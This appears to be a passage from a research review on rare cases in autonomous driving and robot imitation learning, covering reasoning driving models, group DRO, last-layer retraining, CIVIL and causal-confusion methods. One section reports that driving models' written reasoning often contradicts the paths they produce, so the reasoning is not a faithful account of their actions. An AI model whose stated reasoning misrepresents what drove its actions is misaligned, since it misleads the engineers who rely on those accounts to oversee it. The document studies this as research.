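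The two positions are more compatible than the companies' arguments suggest. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive are end-to-end models, and targeted scenes improved both. The remaining dispute is over how many rare cases a large, varied data collection covers without targeting them. Settling it would require spending the same budget on each approach with the same model, then testing both on rare cases that neither developer had chosen, which none of these trials did.

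### Driving models that write out their reasoning

A *reasoning driving model* takes in images and text, then writes out its reasoning before giving a path. Its developers hope that general knowledge will help it in situations missing from its driving data. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested such models on KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of a thousand unusual scenes, including road closures, accidents and bad weather, that none of the models had trained on.

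A path scores 10 if it resembles an expert's, 7 if it is right except for its speed, and 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, for example by going straight on when told to turn right. Jerky or winding paths in these groups lose up to 2 points. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. The table also shows how often the path matched every action in the written reasoning, and how often the stated actions scored better than the path when the two disagreed and did not tie:

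| Model | Writes out reasoning | Mean score | Median score | Path fully matches reasoning | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.5 | | |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.5 | | |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.5 | | |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.5 | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.5 | 39% | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.5 | 16% | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.5 | 14% | 38% |

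Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models did better on average than every model without reasoning, but the fourth, AutoVLA, did worse than UniAD and DMAD, which don't use reasoning. The two Alpamayo models have the same median as UniAD, so their better averages must come from a subset of the scenes.

The written reasoning does not explain the Alpamayo models' lead. When Wagner and colleagues hid it from the part of the model that produces the path, Alpamayo 1.5's mean score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81. Even when they made the reasoning nonsensical, the paths stayed largely sensible. The lead may come from larger size or better training data. Learning to reason may also help during training, since Huang and colleagues report that training on explanations improved planning even when the model no longer wrote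 any.

Across ten reasoning models, including general-purpose ones, the path contradicted at least one stated action in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes. This criterion is strict, because the path has to match all four stated steering and acceleration actions. In one example, the stated actions were to slow down and steer left because the right side of the lane was closed, but the path went straight on at the same speed. Converting the stated actions directly into a path improved the average score in eight of the ten models and lowered it in the two Alpamayo models.

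Wagner and colleagues infer that engineers can trust written reasoning more than people had assumed, because it usually describes a better plan. The reasoning is therefore useful as a plan, but not as a record of what determined the car's action. It could give the police officer as the reason for waiting when the model's path depended on the stationary queue, and an engineer reading it would not discover the spurious feature.

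The test is limited because other road users do not react to the model's path. In a separate comparison, the test score had a correlation of 0.59 with results from a closed-loop simulator, so the score is only a rough substitute for driving.

### When training has not covered the case

However a developer trains a model, there will be some situations it cannot handle. The car needs a fallback for these, and it first has to detect that it is in one. As with harmless objects on the road, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of unfamiliar moments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones (invented figures). If unfamiliar moments make up 0.003 per cent of driving, it would raise more than 300 false alarms for each real one. Seyam and colleagues, citing the same Waymo data set, put the share at under 0.03 per cent, which would still mean more than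 30 false alarms for each real one.

There seem to be no public figures for how well commercial cars do this. A small network built by Seyam and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difficulty, although they designed it to find training scenes, not to warn a car. On 5,119 recorded scenes, SparseDrive planned a path into a collision about 82 times. The network predicted 78 collisions, 47 of them correctly, so it missed about 35 and raised 31 false alarms. It had exact positions for everything in the scene, which a car on the road doesn't have.

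Unfamiliar inputs are also not always the dangerous ones. A truck full of trees is unfamiliar, but a car can follow it like any other truck. The scene with the road worker holding a stop-sign pole contains only familiar objects, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs might not react to it.

Stopping, the obvious response once a car has detected a problem, is not always safe. In another comparison, Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scripted threats, with either full braking or a calculated escape as the correct response. Full braking lowered the collision rate from 37.5 to 33.1 per cent, and the escapes lowered it to 30.8. The researchers note that stopping works well when there is one threatening vehicle and no cross traffic, but real roads are often more complicated. A stopped car may be hit from behind, block an ambulance or stand in rising water, and pulling over made the Cruise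 crash worse. Choosing a safe place to stop also requires some of the understanding of the scene that the car lacks.

A remote helper can supply that understanding if there is time. At 25 mph a car covers about 370 feet in ten seconds, so it has to slow down or stop while a person studies the images and replies. This works at a dead traffic light or a blocked street, but the Cruise car had less than three seconds between the first collision and its own. Helpers are also in short supply when many cars need them at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

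A developer can instead narrow the operational design domain so that the car never meets the situation, as Waymo did after its recalls over floods and work zones. This works for conditions that a forecast or map reveals in advance, such as snow. Only 5 per cent of NVIDIA's recordings came from roads with snow or ice, and a company that lacks such data can keep its cars parked in winter weather. But a person can fall off a scooter on any street on a clear day, and no practical restriction would keep a car from encountering this.

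## Trials of telling a model what matters

Even after researchers collect or generate rare cases, the training procedure still has to work out which part of each case determined the right answer. People often know this already, and researchers have tried to pass that knowledge to models by having people label examples, mark the relevant objects, answer questions about what an expert would do, or only score the model's attempts.

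### Labelling groups of examples

Suppose a developer knows that backgrounds mislead a bird classifier, as in Waterbirds, and labels each training image with one of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training would still minimise the average loss, or error, over all the images. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss.

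For example, one model might have a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on the other three groups, while another has 0.3 on all four (invented figures). Waterbirds on land make up only about 1 per cent of the training images, so the first model has an average loss of about 0.12 and ranks higher under ordinary training, which minimises the average. The second ranks higher under group DRO because its worst loss is 0.3, compared with 2.0 for the first.

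The objective works only while the worst group's training loss is still substantial, so developers also have to keep the network from memorising the few examples in that group, for instance with a stronger penalty on large weights.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. A cheaper method needs such labels only for a small extra set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from the fact that a network's last layer only weighs up features that earlier layers have computed. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

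| Training images whose background matched the bird | Usual test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network in the last row was trained without any mismatched backgrounds and did worse than guessing on images that had them. It still recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed, so it had learned the right features but gave the background too much weight.

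The remedy freezes the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. The background no longer predicts the bird there, so the retrained layer gives the background little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this method matched or outperformed the best methods of 2022 on standard tests, with a fraction of the computation.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a digit above each picture indicated the label. In most versions, the networks still contained usable information about the harder feature, but they did not when the pictures were photographs of cars and trucks and the digit matched the label every time. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*,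 Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical images the method can help the group on which a model does worst but leaves the model susceptible to spurious features.

More recent methods try to infer the groups. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of each class and measures how much closer each training example is to its own class's average than to the other's. A waterbird on land should resemble both classes, so this margin should be small. The method splits the data at the median margin and treats the halves as two environments for invariant risk minimisation, which is meant to find links that hold in both.

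In Waterbirds, 240 training images have mismatched backgrounds. Even if all 240 fell into the low-margin half, the background would still match the bird in 90 per cent of that half's images, compared with all of the images in the other half. Invariant risk minimisation depends on such differences between groups.

Wang and colleagues then refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network and kept the best. Their average worst-group accuracy was 87.0 per cent, against 83.9 for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. They took the earlier results from other papers, which used different procedures, so part of the three-point gain may come from those differences.

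Even this method uses group labels to refit the last layer and choose the final network, so someone still has to know that the background is the problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also used group labels to select the final version of every method it compared, including those that train without them.

### Marking the objects that matter

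A person demonstrating a task to a robot can also point out the relevant objects. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), teachers stuck small patterned cubes on these objects so that a camera could track their positions. They also named the objects aloud during the demonstration. Software found the named objects in the images and blacked out everything else. One network learned the task from the blacked-out images. A second learned to extract the same features as the first, but from the full images, so the trained robot needed neither cubes nor speech.

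The researchers tested a real robot arm on four tasks: stirring or scooping food in a pan, pressing a button, picking up a cup and pulling a bowl across a table. They gave it 10 demonstrations for the button and 20 for each of the others. Each set contained a misleading correlation. For instance, a tomato can always stood on the table when the pan held vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it held meat. In the tests these correlations no longer held, and CIVIL succeeded more often than two other methods in all four tasks. One of those methods also received the outlines of the relevant objects but succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of tests. Dai and colleagues suggest it failed partly because it still used features from the whole image.

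Marking takes time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations. In a study with ten students, each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 demonstrations without marking and about 9 with it. When trained on seven minutes of marked data, the robot succeeded in roughly 21 of 27 test runs (over 77 per cent), compared with roughly 11 of 27 (about 40 per cent) when trained on seven minutes of unmarked data.

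Ignoring clutter probably accounts for only part of that gain. The robot failed to pick up the cup in 48 per cent of tests without marking and 15 per cent with it, although the cup always started in the same place. The cubes gave exact positions, which may have made the grip more precise.

In a simulated test, the training demonstrations showed a block on the left or right of a table. After 120 of them, CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly placed blocks, labelled with their positions.

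### Finding the causes by experiment

Sometimes nobody can list the relevant inputs, but an expert can still say what to do in a given situation. De Haan and colleagues, who showed that an imitating policy can mistake the expert's previous action for a cause, used such expert answers to search for the true causes. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or about a billion for 30 inputs. They trained their network on randomly chosen sets, replacing the other inputs with zeros, so that it could act on any set.

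To choose among the sets, the researchers looked for situations where the sets led to the most different actions, and asked the expert what to do there. If one set leads the car to brake and another doesn't, the expert's answer counts against one of them. The version that compares total task scores needs no expert. In both versions, they assumed that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the result, which reduces the search from a billion sets to 30 numbers.

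Expert queries improved the policies in MountainCar and Hopper. A standard method, which asks the expert about the states a policy reaches, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well. The queries did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well. Scored attempts worked better. In Pong, the search kept the inputs describing the ball and paddles and dropped those describing the digit that showed the previous action.

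Both versions need each input to represent one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together with a random rotation, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Every pixel in a camera image can carry both relevant and irrelevant information, so the researchers first had to compress the games' images into 30 or 50 numbers. They tested their remedy only in these fairly simple artificial settings.

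*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both queries and scores by varying how each demonstration starts. In its version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, a coloured square in the image shows the expert's last action. The experimenter starts each demonstration with the cart and pole in a random state. At first the square's colour is unrelated to the pole, because the expert has not acted yet. The two later become linked, because the expert's actions depend on the pole and determine the colour.

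The method therefore examines only the first time step. It keeps an input if some part of the starting state is statistically linked both to that input and to the expert's next few actions, and masks it otherwise. In CartPole it masked the square, and the policy did nearly as well as one trained on images in which a person had covered the square. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the method beat ordinary imitation but did less well than covering the misleading signal by hand.

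Pfrommer and colleagues proved that the method will not mask an input that truly influences the expert, provided that several conditions hold:

- The causal links stay the same over time.
- The expert responds only to information that comes from the state of the system, and does so within a fixed number of steps.
- The probabilities involved vary smoothly.
- The starting states cover every possible state.
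- The number of demonstrations grows without limit.

The last two conditions matter most for rare cases. The software also ignores links weaker than a small threshold, so in practice it could mask a real but weak cause no matter how many demonstrations it had. Setting the starting state is easy in a simulator and possible on a test track, but not in ordinary traffic.

### Learning which inputs to use

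Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the search with scored attempts to a more complex policy called ACT, which plans a robot's movements in chunks. Their version, Causal-ACT, has a mask that switches image features on or off. In a simulator, a two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. The researchers then removed the six cubes. The table gives the share of complete transfers after that change:

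| Policy and training | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT, six cubes in fixed places | 23% |
| ACT, six cubes with varied places and colours | 34% |
| ACT, one to six cubes, equally often | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, mask chosen by the search | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, every input connected | 2% |

With the cubes still on the table, ACT succeeded 89 per cent of the time and Causal-ACT 96 per cent. The search therefore prevented most of the loss without new demonstrations, although varying the number of cubes in the demonstrations worked better.

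Chen and colleagues caution that the model had little training with every input connected. Given their design, this is a more likely explanation for the 2 per cent success rate than harm from irrelevant inputs. Training switched each of 153,600 image features on or off at random, so almost every mask kept between 76,000 and 77,600 of them, and the network never trained with anything close to the full set. Ordinary ACT, which did train with all its inputs, succeeded 23 per cent of the time in the same test.

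It is also doubtful that the search found the true causes, because scores from 50 trial runs cannot determine separate values for 153,600 features. It probably found one of many masks that worked. Even a random mask more than doubled ACT's success rate, so much of the benefit may come from training the policy to cope with missing inputs. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the trial runs included the extra cubes. If the runs left the cubes out, the search used the test conditions to choose the mask.

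### When a rare case depends on the masked input

All these methods depend on someone knowing what matters, or on trials that reveal it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher might forget an essential object. A teacher showing a robot how to stir a pan would name the pan and the spoon, but probably not a child's hand reaching across the counter, because no child was there. The robot would then learn to ignore everything else, including a child's hand.

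Group labels have a similar gap, because the worst group can only be the worst of the groups somebody listed. Listing more groups soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no properties of a road scene, such as rain, darkness or the presence of a police officer, make about a million groups. Most would be empty even in a large collection, and many of the rest would contain a single scene, which might be mislabeled.

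Experiments can miss rare causes too. Suppose an input matters in one run out of 10,000. Fifty trial runs have a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a run, and even 1,000 demonstrations have about a 10 per cent chance. An officer's hand signals could therefore look irrelevant in every run, and a search that rewards simpler or steadier driving might discard them as an input. The guarantee by Pfrommer and colleagues does not prevent this, because it applies only as the number of demonstrations approaches infinity.

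Whether a mask is worth the risk depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs. If an input causes a needless stop once in 1,000 scenes but prevents a collision once in a million, and the collision is 10,000 times as harmful as the stop, masking the input does ten times as much harm as good. One precaution is to mask the input for the policy but keep a separate, cruder check that uses every input. In the Cruise crash, such a check finally made the car brake. This kind of check will also bring back some of the false alarms that the mask removed.

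Developers can lose rare examples in the same way they lose rare inputs. They often clean data by discarding outliers, the examples a model fits worst. Suppose 10,000 recorded scenes include 50 with wrong labels and 20 real exceptions, and all 70 are among the 100 scenes the model fits worst. Discarding those 100 scenes removes every exception along with the errors. Accuracy on ordinary test scenes might rise, so the developer would see no sign of the loss.

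*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* cites methods that instead treat a high loss as a sign that an example belongs to a neglected group. These methods have the same drawback as boosting, because in the invented data set they would promote 50 errors along with 20 exceptions. A person could separate the errors from the exceptions by checking 100 scenes by hand, but a fleet with ten million scenes would have 100,000 to check.

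### Can pretraining supply relevance without labels?

A model pretrained on a wide range of images and text might already have learned what usually matters, even in situations its developers never thought of. The Waterbirds results give this some support. Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet-pretrained networks recognised birds well even after training on images in which the background predicted every label. In a comparable test with cars and trucks, their networks without pretraining failed to learn the harder feature. The two tasks differ, so this is only a hint that pretraining was the reason.

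The same results show that pretraining gave the networks the right features but didn't stop them from relying on the background. Their worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent. Dai and colleagues found a similar problem with features from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In a simulated task that depended on whether a light was on, CLIP features did significantly worse than CIVIL, perhaps because CLIP had learned from real photographs. But they also worked poorly in early trials on the real robot, where that explanation doesn't apply.

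These models are old or small by 2026 standards, and larger ones handle changed scenes and irrelevant sentences better. The driving models that write out their reasoning are a more relevant test because they combine broad pretraining with driving. They often described a better plan than the path they produced, which suggests that a model can contain the right knowledge without its actions depending on it.

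Pretraining and human marking can also work together. In CIVIL, the teacher named what mattered aloud, such as "cup", and pretrained software matched the word to a region of the image. Dai and colleagues propose that robots should also remind and question their teachers during a demonstration. A pretrained model could suggest the questions, such as what the robot should do if a child reached towards the pan. The teacher would then judge the suggested cases, which is easier than thinking of every case in advance.
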